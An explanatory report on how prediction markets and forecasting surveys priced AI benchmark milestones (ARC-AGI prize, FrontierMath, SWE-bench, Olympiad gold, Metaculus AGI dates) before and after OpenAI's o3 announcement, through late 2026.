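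No copy of Pfau's market from the week after the announcement is available. The closest substitute is the sidebar on Manifold's *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* page, which lists the current prices of related markets. Four copies of that page survive. Pfau's market is at 57% in a copy archived in February 2025 and at 51% in an undated copy that is probably older. The third copy dates from 7 June 2025, and the fourth is later. The table compares the first three.

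| Grand prize claimed | Undated, probably older | Stored February 2025 | 7 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| by end of 2025 (Pfau) | 51 | 57 | 20 |
| before January 2026 | 48 | 53 | 12 |
| by end of 2026 | 55 | 68 | 37 |
| before 2027 | 69 | 78 | 33 |
| before 2030 | 78 | 83 | 86 |

The 57% price may be from before or after o3. The same sidebar lists a market on whether anyone would claim the prize in 2024, at 4%, so its prices date from no later than about the turn of the year. They could easily be from before o3. Pfau's market had been at 54% when a trader bought shares because of a November 2024 paper about test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights while it works on a puzzle. A 4% price for the 2024 prize would also be odd in late December, after ARC Prize had announced that nobody had won it. On the other hand, all five prices are higher than in the other copy, and Manifold's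 price for general AI before 2029 rose from 37% to 44%. These increases would fit a date after o3, but any good news about AI would have had the same effect.

If the 57% price dates from the days after o3, the price rose 8 points, or 0.32 in log-odds. That would have been a mild reaction to a widely discussed AI result, and a sensible one given the rules. It would also have been smaller than the 10-point gap between two markets on practically the same event. In the stored copy, one gives the prize a 68% chance "by end of 2026" and the other gives it a 78% chance "before 2027". An 8-point rise is therefore weak evidence that expectations changed.

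### Checking the fall against the calendar

By 29 October 2025 Pfau's market was at 12%, according to the sidebar of Greenblatt's. A fall from 49% to 12% looks like a collapse in confidence. But 380 days had been left on 16 December 2024, and 63 days were left on 29 October, which is 16.6% of the time. The time-decay formula gives

1 − (1 − 0.49)^0.166 ≈ 0.11.

The passage of time alone would have moved the price to 11%, and the actual price was 12%, so the prices on these two dates don't show a reversal.

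The check is weaker than it looks, because different starting prices decay to nearly the same value when a deadline is close. If the price after o3 was 57%, time decay would have brought it down to about 13%. The observed 12% is between the values expected from the two starting prices, so it doesn't show whether o3 moved the price or whether any move lasted.

In June, with 207 days to go, the price was 20%. Time decay alone would have brought it to 31% from a start of 49%, or to 37% from a start of 57%. Traders had therefore lost confidence during the first half of the year, by more than o3 could have added even on the most generous estimate. After June the price fell more slowly than time decay predicted, which alone would have taken it from 20% to under 7% by late October.

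That slow finish probably reflected the small return on betting No rather than renewed optimism. Manifold's separate market on the prize for the new puzzles, *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?*, was at 8% in September 2025 and 9% in November, around the time the contest closed to new submissions with no entry near 85%. A Yes outcome was very unlikely by then, but buying No at 91% would have earned only about 10% in play money, so the last ten points or so of these prices mean little. Pfau's market was at 7% in the fourth copy of the sidebar.

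Among the longer markets, if the stored copy dates from late December 2024, time decay alone would have lowered the price for the end of 2026 from 68% to 59% by June, but it fell to 37%. The price for "before 2027" would have fallen from 78% to 69%, but it fell to 33%. The price for 2030 rose slightly, from 83% to 86%. Traders still expected someone to win the prize eventually, but later than they had thought.

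### New puzzles and a weaker o3

Two events in the spring of 2025 could have caused this. On 24 March ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 and moved its contest to the new puzzles, which have the same format as the old ones but are much harder for AI systems. ARC Prize found that people it recruited for testing averaged 60%, and that each puzzle had been solved by at least two of them within two attempts.

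Pfau had written in advance that his 85% bar would not change if ARC Prize altered the requirements, and his market's title soon specified "v1, 2024 dataset". His traders were betting on a high score on puzzles that the contest no longer used and that fewer people would be trying to solve. The other grand-prize markets followed the contest to ARC-AGI-2. In June the price was 20% for the old puzzles and 12% for the new ones. During the winter, when both markets were about the same puzzles, their prices had been three or four points apart. One commenter on Pfau's market had complained about the switch in December, on behalf of teams that had spent months on the old set.

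On 16 April, OpenAI released o3 to the public. ARC Prize tested it within days, and it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, about the same as Berman's program had scored the year before. At the high setting o3 often returned no answer, so ARC Prize left those runs off its leaderboard. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 3% or less at both the low and medium settings. In December François Chollet, who created the puzzles, had guessed that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of compute. The released version scored unexpectedly far below that, although he had been talking about the demonstration version.

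The surviving prices can't separate the effect of the new puzzles from that of the weaker o3, because no copy dates from the three weeks between the two releases. The new puzzles seem to have mattered more, since prices fell where the target had changed. The weaker o3 should also have hurt Greenblatt's market, since commercial models were the only realistic way to win it, but two months later its 2026 option was at 91%. Its traders evidently assumed that OpenAI or a competitor would soon sell something as good as the December demonstration for much less money.

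### Betting on the 2025 contest

ARC-AGI-2 gave forecasters a new set of questions, this time about a contest whose scores they could follow on a public leaderboard. ARC Prize (2025) announced in December that NVARC had won with 24.03%, at a cost of about $0.20 per puzzle, and that the runner-up had scored 16.53%. None of the 1,455 teams came close to the 85% needed for the grand prize, which went unclaimed for a second year.

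Forecasters on Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) did well, giving a 54% chance to a score of 20–30%, 28% to 30–45%, and 1% to 85% or more. But there were only 17 of them, and they could update until 4 November, when the contest was over apart from the final scoring. Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) had 124 forecasters. Their median for the top public score at the end of August was 24%, with half of the probability between 22% and 27%. That question covered an earlier date and a different set of puzzles from the final ranking, so the match with NVARC's 24% is partly luck. Still, when forecasting closed on 1 August, few of them expected a breakthrough.

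Manifold's traders were too optimistic. An undated copy of Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, in which only 29 people had traded, shows an expected winning score of 41.5%. Traders put nearly three-quarters of the probability on scores of 30% or higher and 23% on the correct range, 20% to 30%. The copy is probably much older than Good Judgment Open's final forecast, so the comparison is unfair to Manifold.

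Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*, which 78 people traded, shows more clearly what went wrong. Early on, some traders posted orders to buy No at 50% and 60%, so others must have been willing to pay about that much for Yes. After one trader noticed that the title and description did not seem to match, that trader and another worked out in the comments that only open-source entries with about $50 of compute counted, not scores by commercial models. Another trader had asked what commercial models had to do with this market, and a later comment mentions a linked market that rose above 50% in anticipation of GPT-5 and then dropped when the model disappointed.

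The market resolved No on 5 December because commercial systems did not count. By then one had passed 50%. The company Poetiq had built software around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, at roughly $30 per puzzle. The best commercial model on its own, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. Anyone who bought Yes because they expected AI companies to reach 50% in 2025 lost the bet despite being right about the companies. The trader who regretted not reading the fine print in December 2024 had made the same mistake about o3, but had been able to sell. In the newest comment on the page, written after the market closed, a user asks whether there is any chance of reopening it for GPT-5.2.

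Traders in these markets seem to have made the same mistake repeatedly. After a strong commercial result, they raised the price of an event that depended on open-source entries with a tiny budget. Commercial systems reached the scores the traders had in mind within a year in both cases, but the open-source entries lagged by much more than a year. General enthusiasm about AI does not explain the error, because Metaculus's four forecasters had made the opposite mistake when cost and openness did not matter.

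### Scores and prizes in late 2026

Commercial models have now passed 85% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The newsletter writer Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in July 2026 that the largest version of that model scored above 90% on each, at a negligible cost per puzzle. In April 2025, no publicly available version of o3 had scored above 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

Part of that progress may come from the models' familiarity with the test. ARC Prize wrote in December 2025 that it believed developers' systems were overfitting to both sets, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cited a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning matched the numbers in a puzzle to the colours that ARC uses, although the instructions had not mentioned ARC or colours and the puzzle was given as plain numbers. The model had clearly been trained on a lot of ARC material, but ARC Prize could not tell how much this had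 added to the scores.

Small models have also improved, at least on the old puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It was trained from scratch on ARC data, and training and testing together took a little over four hours on a single graphics processor. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and a combination of eight such models solved about 80%. On the same public set, o3 scored 82.8% in its low-compute setting. The combination solved only about 22% of ARC-AGI-2, so small systems still show the gap between the old and new puzzles that opened in March 2025.

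That gap has kept the grand prize out of reach. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, combined a program that uses no neural network with NVARC's winning system from 2025 and scored 31.53% on the 2026 contest's leaderboard. That is about seven points higher than NVARC alone, although the leaderboard and the final ranking use different puzzles. An open system would still have to solve nearly three times as many puzzles to reach 85%.

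ARC Prize has meanwhile changed the rules for its grand prize. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026 is the last year of the contest on these puzzles, so the grand prize will go to the top score, whatever it is. The winner receives $425,000 if the entry meets the open-source and other conditions. A separate $200,000 bonus will go to the first eligible entry to reach 85%, and ARC Prize intends to carry it over to 2027 if none does.

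This makes Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* hard to interpret. Its main rule requires 85% on ARC-AGI-2 or an official successor. If ARC Prize changes the threshold, a further clause instead requires it to pay out, or commit to paying out, the prize it calls the grand prize. The market will very probably resolve No under the main rule, but an ordinary winner with 35% might be enough for a Yes under the further clause.

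The price was 46% in February 2026 and 45% on 17 June. Time decay alone would have lowered it to about 32% by then, so traders had become more confident given the time left, even though no open system had made much progress. The new prize rules are the most likely reason. An automated trading account that considered only the 85% condition put the chance at about 12%, citing the 2025 winner's score of 24% and the tight budget. Its estimate was 33 points below the market price mostly because it and other traders interpreted the question differently. Prices for later deadlines depend less on this interpretation. Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before 2030?* was at 81% in February 2026, slightly below its 86% in June 2025.

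Forecasters have also moved on to ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. In June, traders on Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* gave a 52% chance that it would happen before January 2027, although the best score before July was 1.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% on 3 September, for a run that cost $26,000. The market settles by ARC Prize's verified leaderboard, which displays only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, according to the notes to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. If ARC Prize applies that limit to ARC-AGI-3, traders on this market may argue about it, as traders on Greenblatt's market did in 2024.

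No one has yet won the grand prize. Teams can submit ARC-AGI-2 entries until 2 November 2026, and ARC Prize plans to announce the results on 4 December.

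## FrontierMath and other benchmark forecasts before and after o3

Almost no ARC-AGI prices survive from the weeks around the o3 announcement. The record for FrontierMath is better because AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, was running a forecasting survey. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, it asked people to predict the best scores that AI systems would reach by 31 December 2025. OpenAI announced o3 twenty days into the survey, so the responses include forecasts made before and after the announcement.

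### The survey and the people who took it

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. Every question was optional. Five were about benchmarks, and the rest covered OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models, the revenue of three AI companies, and how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

Besides FrontierMath, the benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified (500 programming problems from real Python projects), Cybench (40 tasks from professional hacking competitions), OSWorld (everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document) and RE-Bench (seven open-ended machine-learning problems). Scores are percentages except on RE-Bench, where 0 matches the performance of the code a system is given at the start and 1 matches an engineer's reference solution. For each benchmark, the survey form described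 the tasks and gave the best AI score so far.

AI Digest found its respondents through X, its newsletter and its staff's contacts. According to Epoch AI, which later analysed the results with AI Digest, 73% of them reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Because the respondents expected faster progress than most people, they should have been more likely to anticipate o3's FrontierMath score.

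### FrontierMath forecasts before and after o3

When the survey opened, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared the best FrontierMath score, 2%. Within three weeks, on 20 December, OpenAI reported about 25% for o3. Binksmith and colleagues point out that this was already higher than earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30 points below the final result of 40.7% before o3 and around 10 points above it afterward. The medians were therefore roughly 10% and 50%. Forecasters raised their estimate by about 40 points after the best score had risen by 22. They had evidently concluded that the starting point was higher and that o3's method would keep producing gains.

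The survey's overall median of 40% was very close to the actual result, partly by luck, because it combined forecasts made before o3 that were far too low with later ones that were somewhat too high. The survey's forecast would have been about 10% if AI Digest had closed it on 19 December, and about 50% if it had opened on 21 December.

Early forecasts may have been low partly because of how the form described the benchmark. Respondents read that FrontierMath problems typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, and that three winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, had found them exceptionally hard. But Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, puts about a quarter of the problems at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level in its analysis. A score of 25% is much less surprising on that description, although models don't solve the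 problems strictly in order of difficulty.

Different people answered before and after o3, so comparing the two medians doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The people who answered in the survey's first three weeks may have differed from those who answered in January, some of whom may have come because o3 had made them curious. The January respondents had also seen other news, including a rise in the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 62% during December.

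AI Digest also updated the best scores shown on the form, but only several weeks after the launch, according to Epoch AI, so some people who answered after o3 probably still saw the old ones. For example, some respondents explained SWE-bench Verified forecasts that started from 55%, although o3's reported score was 71.7%. Outdated figures would have held the later median down and made o3's effect look smaller. But the later form showed 24% for FrontierMath where the earlier one had shown 2%, and people who know little about a benchmark tend to start from whatever number they are shown, so part of the 40-point difference could be a reaction to the form.

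Metaculus ran the same question and let its users update their forecasts. An undated copy of its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, almost certainly from before o3, shows a median of 14% from five forecasters. On 22 February 2025, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) showed a median of 65.7% from 15 forecasters, with the middle half of the forecast between 52% and 78.5%. The Metaculus groups were tiny, but they started near the survey's early median and then went even further above the result. The last estimate, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4%.

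The survey's leaderboard gives some idea of how much knowing about o3 helped. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by AI Futures Project, which designed the survey with AI Digest, counts 138 people on the leaderboard who forecast before o3 and 275 who forecast after it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works at AI Futures Project, finished 41st overall and 8th among those who forecast before o3. Early forecasters therefore took 8 of the top 41 places. They made up a third of the field, so they would have taken about 14 if timing made no difference. Later forecasters were about twice as likely to finish in the top 41.

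Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, finished third even though she entered her predictions on 13 December, a week before o3 was announced. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

### How the five benchmark forecasts turned out

The table gives the best score on the form, the median forecast of all respondents and the result, as Epoch AI published them.

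| Benchmark | Best score shown (after update for o3) | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Binksmith and colleagues say that forecasts submitted after o3 were generally more bullish, so the other medians also combine forecasts made before and after o3.

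SWE-bench Verified is the one benchmark on which the survey's overall median forecast was too high, and o3 may be part of the reason. The survey counted only scores from a single submitted solution per problem, and Binksmith and colleagues excluded o3's 71.7% because they understood it to be the best of five attempts. A best-of-five score counts a problem as solved if any of the five solutions passes the hidden tests, so a model with a 40% chance of solving a problem in one attempt would have a 92% chance of getting credit for it. A programmer at work can't use the hidden tests to choose among attempts.

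The best eligible score was 62% at the end of December and did not reach 70% until the spring of 2025. But the updated form gave the current score as 71.7%, nearly ten points too high, and some respondents argued from that figure that the benchmark was on the steep part of its curve and would soon be close to its maximum of around 90%. Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that scores had stopped near 80%, because different models had together solved 87% of the problems. It doubted that faulty problems explained this.

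The Cybench forecasts also started from too low a score. AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured o1 at 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, to 62%. The same gain from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. Some respondents had expected companies not to publish high hacking scores because they would bring more scrutiny, but Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had reproduced.

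The OSWorld result is the hardest to interpret because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the starting score of 24.5% and the final score of 72.6% come from substantially different tests. Epoch AI first reported the final score as 66.3% and corrected it after publication. For RE-Bench, the final score of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's result on only five of the seven tasks, so the near-perfect forecast of 1.1 may also be partly luck.

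More than a hundred respondents per benchmark also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges did, compared with 76.5% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. That is good calibration for a year in which the FrontierMath record rose twentyfold. These figures combine ranges given before and after o3, and the early FrontierMath ranges were probably worse.

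People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but they were no more accurate. Their average score on the five benchmarks was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others (higher is better), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

### How much o3's 25% was worth

OpenAI's chart showed two results for o3, a dark bar at about 8% and a lighter one that reached 25%. Eli Lifland, one of the survey's designers, guessed that the dark bar was for a single attempt at each problem and the lighter one for a much more expensive run. The expense mattered for the forecasts because the survey's rules did not let an AI system spend more on computing than it would cost to pay a person for the same result.

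In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, which used the survey's rules, a trader asked Lifland what the answer would be if nothing better than o3 came along. The trader's own guess was 5–10%. Lifland replied with an estimate. He supposed that o3 had spent $20 per problem to get 8% and $10,000 to get 25%, and that a graduate student would need a budget of about $200 per problem to get 8% and $1,000 to get 25%. He then drew a line through each pair of points, with cost on a logarithmic scale, and looked for the score at which the two lines cross. Let t go from 0 at a score of 8% to 1 at 25%. The base-10 logarithms of the costs are then

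1.30 + 2.70t for o3 and 2.30 + 0.70t for the student.

o3 and the student cost the same at t = 0.5, a score of about 16%. At higher scores o3 costs more, so a higher score wouldn't count.

Lifland then lowered his estimates for o3 to $7 and $1,200 after learning more about what Epoch AI's staff had meant by the cost of the evaluation. This moved the crossing point to 24%, the number on the updated survey form, where an asterisk marked it as unconfirmed. Because OpenAI had not published the cost, o3's FrontierMath result could have counted as 8%, 16% or 24%, depending on the estimate used. Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* used 25.2% as its starting point, without adjusting for cost.

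Another doubt arose in January 2025, when it became widely known that OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath from Epoch AI and had access to the problems and their solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch AI held back. The problems were unpublished so that models could not have seen them in training. OpenAI's access doesn't prove that it trained on them, but outsiders had to trust the company that it had not, and they could not test the December version of o3 themselves.

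Epoch AI tested the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, and the model's highest score was about 18.7%, roughly six points below the 25% OpenAI reported in December. With several hundred problems, chance alone would shift a score of 25% by two or three points, so the gap was probably real. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI inflated the December result, because the released model was a different one, which also scored below the December model on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI says that its scores are often somewhat lower than the companies' own.

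The gap explains part of the overshoot in the later forecasts. Respondents after o3 started from 24% on OpenAI's measure and expected a gain of about 26 points, but the survey took its final score from Epoch AI's tests, where the score rose 22 points, from 18.7% to 40.7%. Forecasters who expected 50% therefore overestimated progress during 2025 by only about four points, and most of the remaining error came from a starting score that Epoch AI could not reproduce.

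### Redrawn ranges on Manifold

Manifold opened markets on each of the survey's questions. Its original FrontierMath market offered five ranges, four of them below 30%, which suggests that its creator expected the score to fall below 30%. On 18 January 2025 the top range, 30–100%, was at 89% in a version of the market with only 13 traders, who used a currency they could exchange for cash prizes.

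The market gave little information once one wide range held 89%, so Manifold opened another with the ranges 0–35%, 35–40%, 40–45%, 45–50%, 50–65% and 65–100%. It explained that starting with twenty narrow ranges would have spread trading too thinly, and promised to open a new market whenever AI exceeded expectations. As a result, no single market has comparable prices from before and after o3.

The cash version of Manifold's new market closed on 12 February with a 38% chance of a score of 65% or higher and a 21% chance of a score of 50–65%. The median was therefore about 56%, fairly close to the survey's later median and Metaculus's 65.7%. All three post-o3 forecasts were too high, by roughly 10, 15 and 25 points.

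By the autumn traders had gone from overestimating the top score to underestimating it. On 29 October the mana version on Manifold, with 113 traders, gave 57% to 0–35% and only 9% to 40–45%, the correct range. The low forecast was reasonable at the time, because the best score Epoch AI had seen in a single run that autumn was 29%. But Epoch also found that models had solved 57% of the problems in at least one run. Models could already solve many more problems, though unreliably, so traders who knew this had a reason to expect a higher score from the next good model. By 21 December the top score was 40.7%.

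Traders on the redrawn market also argued for months about whose scores to believe. OpenAI had reported 32% for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, running in OpenAI's own software with access to Python. That was more than double Epoch AI's measurement. One trader compared OpenAI's number to an SAT score from someone who had unlimited time and internet access and threw out their nine worst attempts. Another replied that OpenAI had let the model revise its work without seeing the correct answers, which made it a different system but didn't make the result false. Manifold had already used the 32% score to settle the original market at the 30–100% range, months before any model Epoch AI tested reached that range.

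The same confusion arose over an OpenAI agent that scored 49% with 16 tries per problem. Users of Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* cited a recent 49% as a reason to raise their forecasts, although a best-of-16 score would not have counted in the survey. That question had 293 forecasters and resolved No. Polymarket users traded $155,000 on a contract with a higher threshold, Accrue's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025?* The year's best result was less than half the required score.

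### Will an AI score above 85%?

The longest price series covering the periods before and after o3 comes from Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* and its "before 2028" version. Some of the prices come from lists of related markets shown beside other Manifold questions, including *Before 2028, will any AI model achieve the same or greater benchmarks* for January 2025 and *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark* for April. The table shows the prices in percent, next to what the January price would have become through time decay alone.

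| Date | Before 2027 | Decay from 63% | Before 2028 | Decay from 74% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2024 | 31 | | | |
| 16 December 2024 | 29 | | | |
| 31 January 2025 | 63 | 63 | 74 | 74 |
| 11 April 2025 | 55 | 59 | 72 | 72 |
| 21 April 2025 | | | 72 | 71 |
| 12 July 2025 | | | 58 | 68 |
| 17 September 2025 | 33 | 49 | | |
| 19 April 2026 | 35 | 31 | | |

Four days before o3, Manifold put the chance of an AI scoring 85% on FrontierMath before 2027 at 29%. Six weeks later it was 63%. This rise of 1.43 in log-odds is the largest move around o3 among Manifold markets with surviving prices from both before and after it. Some of the rise may be due to R1, which DeepSeek released in the same six weeks, but o3's FrontierMath result is the obvious cause.

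The doubts about o3's score had little visible effect. The January prices are from after the news about OpenAI's funding and access, so these copies would not show a drop from a higher price at New Year. Even so, traders then put the chance at more than twice its level before o3. The price for 2028 was 72% on 11 April and, according to Manifold, still 72% five days after the weaker public o3 was released on 16 April.

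The decline came in the summer, though nothing in particular had discredited o3. In July the price for 2028 was ten points below what time decay predicts, and in September the price for 2027 was 16 points below. Time decay alone would have lowered the pre-o3 forecast of 29% to about 19% by September. The gap between the old and new forecasts had shrunk from 1.50 to 0.72 in log-odds, so about half of the rise had reversed. Traders had expected later models to make jumps like o3's from 2% to 25%, but by September they had seen only small gains.

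An Epoch AI writer described making the same mistake. In May 2025 he expected scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and he considered even 75% reasonable, because a model that could solve most of the graduate-level problems would score about that much. In hindsight he thought he had relied too much on the difficulty levels, since models sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument and sometimes fail on easier problems. He also thought he had given too much weight to o3.

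The reversal did not last either. On 19 April 2026 Manifold had the 2027 question at 35% with 112 traders, slightly above the 31% that January 2025's price would have decayed to. The companion question, *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, was at 45%. A 16 June copy of Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* showed a 99% chance that the top score on FrontierMath's original three levels of difficulty would reach 80% that year. A price that high with half a year left normally means the event has already happened, and the market's creator had said he would wait until about 1 January 2027 to resolve the questions.

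The same page gives a 98.9% probability of a score of 80% on Tier 4, a set of harder problems that Epoch AI added in 2025. A model that scores that high would very probably also exceed 85% on the easier levels, so the 2027 question looks likely to resolve Yes. If it does, the 63% forecast from January 2025, which looked like an overreaction for most of the following year, was better than the 33% forecast that replaced it.

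### The Olympiad market

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, is a useful comparison because far more people bet on it. In February 2022 two writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, publicly disagreed about whether an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve Yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI had done so. By July 2025 it had 2,900 traders and Ṁ5 million in trades.

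The biggest rise came in July 2024, before any reasoning model was released, when Google DeepMind announced that its mathematics systems had reached the silver-medal standard. In the autumn, one Manifold trader placed an order to buy Ṁ10,000 of Yes at 70%. Such an order stays open only while the price is higher, so the market was probably already above 70%. After o3, a trader remarked on "the jump to 85%", and purchases in January 2025 were at 81–82%. A rise from 70% to 85% is 0.89 in log-odds, noticeably less than the move on the FrontierMath question.

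Some traders thought that even this was too much. One wrote that the market's first jump had come from DeepMind's AlphaProof, which works with formal proofs that a computer can check, and that it made no sense for o3 to raise the price as much as it did. The reply was that o3 had opened another way to win, because a later reasoning model might get the gold if AlphaProof got no further. The objection was that o1 and o3 had trouble writing rigorous proofs, and an Olympiad jury gives credit for proofs, not just answers.

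Traders also disagreed about the rules. One wanted to test o3-mini on the 2024 Olympiad at once and settle the market if it reached gold. Another pointed out that an AI built after a contest could have trained on the solutions, and bought Ṁ10,000 of No. Christiano then said that he would judge by the 2025 contest alone. He later published conditions requiring the system to exist before 15 July 2025 and work within the students' time limit of 4.5 hours a day. They also barred a company from making a hundred attempts and reporting only the one that won.

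In February 2025 traders on Manifold were buying at 91%, after DeepMind published a paper on a program that could solve 84% of recent Olympiad geometry problems. Leading language models then scored less than 5% in a test on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which helps select the American team. A commenter on Manifold thought this result should make the site's optimists much less confident, but agreed that language models had never been the most likely route to gold. By 12 July, three days before Christiano's deadline for building the system, the market had fallen to 45%.

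About a week later, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The traders who raised the price because of o3 were therefore right about both the result and the kind of system that would achieve it, while those who halved the price that spring were wrong.

Some forecasters took the result as evidence that crowds systematically underestimate progress on benchmarks. They argue that people judge the gap between scores of 30% and 80% by how much a human would have to improve. Going from the bottom of an Olympiad to a gold medal takes a person years of training, if it is possible at all. But a score of 30% shows that a language model's method works on problems of that kind, and a few more months of the same training may be enough. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, a post on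 an online forum, makes a similar case by extending a trend in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It concludes that a gold medal for a language model was not unlikely. Commenters objected that the method was picked after the result was known, and that a trend for software tasks need not carry over to Olympiad problems.

The gold medal also depended on which problems came up. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. If one more problem had been that hard, both models would have missed gold and a price of 45% would have looked too high. Traders also had to guess whether any company would enter and announce a result in time. One market priced at 45%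 that resolved Yes is therefore weak evidence of bias.

The survey tests the same claim more broadly and gives it mixed support. The forecasts were too low on Cybench, OSWorld and, before o3, FrontierMath, but too high on SWE-bench Verified and, after o3, FrontierMath. The forecasts that were too low were all for benchmarks on which AI systems still scored under 50% at the time. The 2026 price for a score of 80% on FrontierMath was 45% two months before traders treated it as certain, which also fits this pattern. The redrawn FrontierMath market of February 2025 does not fit, because the score was still about 25% and traders expected too much.

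Metaculus forecasters predicting when an open-source AI would win a gold medal barely reacted to o3. The median date in *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) moved from July 2026, in a copy Metaculus published in October 2024, to April 2026 at the end of February 2025. Over the same period, the number of forecasters rose from 281 to 284. The forecast's lower quartile was 4 February 2025, which had already passed without a medal, so many of the forecasts were clearly out of date.

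Polymarket had its own Olympiad contract, with $1 million in trades by 929 traders, according to Struct. Its rules named two settlement sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI as open source before the contest began, and neither OpenAI nor Google had done that. Yes shares ended up trading at a tenth of a cent, even though both companies had a gold-medal result.

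## Metaculus dates for the arrival of general AI, 2024 to 2026

Metaculus's two best-known questions about AI ask when someone will first announce an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system with a person's range of mental abilities. The questions stay open until about 2200, and people who write about AI often quote the community's median date. Around the time of o3, the median moved earlier by about one year on one question and by more than two on the other. By early 2026 both medians were later than they had been before o3. Forecasters may not have completely reversed their views, though, because a median can also move later simply because time has passed without an announcement.

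### What would count as general AI

Metaculus opened the easier question in January 2020. An early version was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, but the site now calls the same milestone "weakly general AI". The harder question, on "general AI", followed in August 2020. Each question requires one system to do four things.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
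|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | 90% on average on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects |
| Mathematics or programming | Score at the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, from pictures of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% on interview-level problems from the APPS programming benchmark, one attempt each |
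| Games or robotics | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions |

In a Turing test, judges talk to a person and a program and try to tell which is which. A Winograd schema is a sentence in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. Both questions also require the system to be unified, so a bundle of separate specialist programs wouldn't count. For example, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem and report its progress during a game.

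Under the settlement rules, a credible statement by the developers that their system can do all this is enough to settle the question, even without a demonstration. The settlement date is the day someone first described the system in public, even if the judges accept it later.

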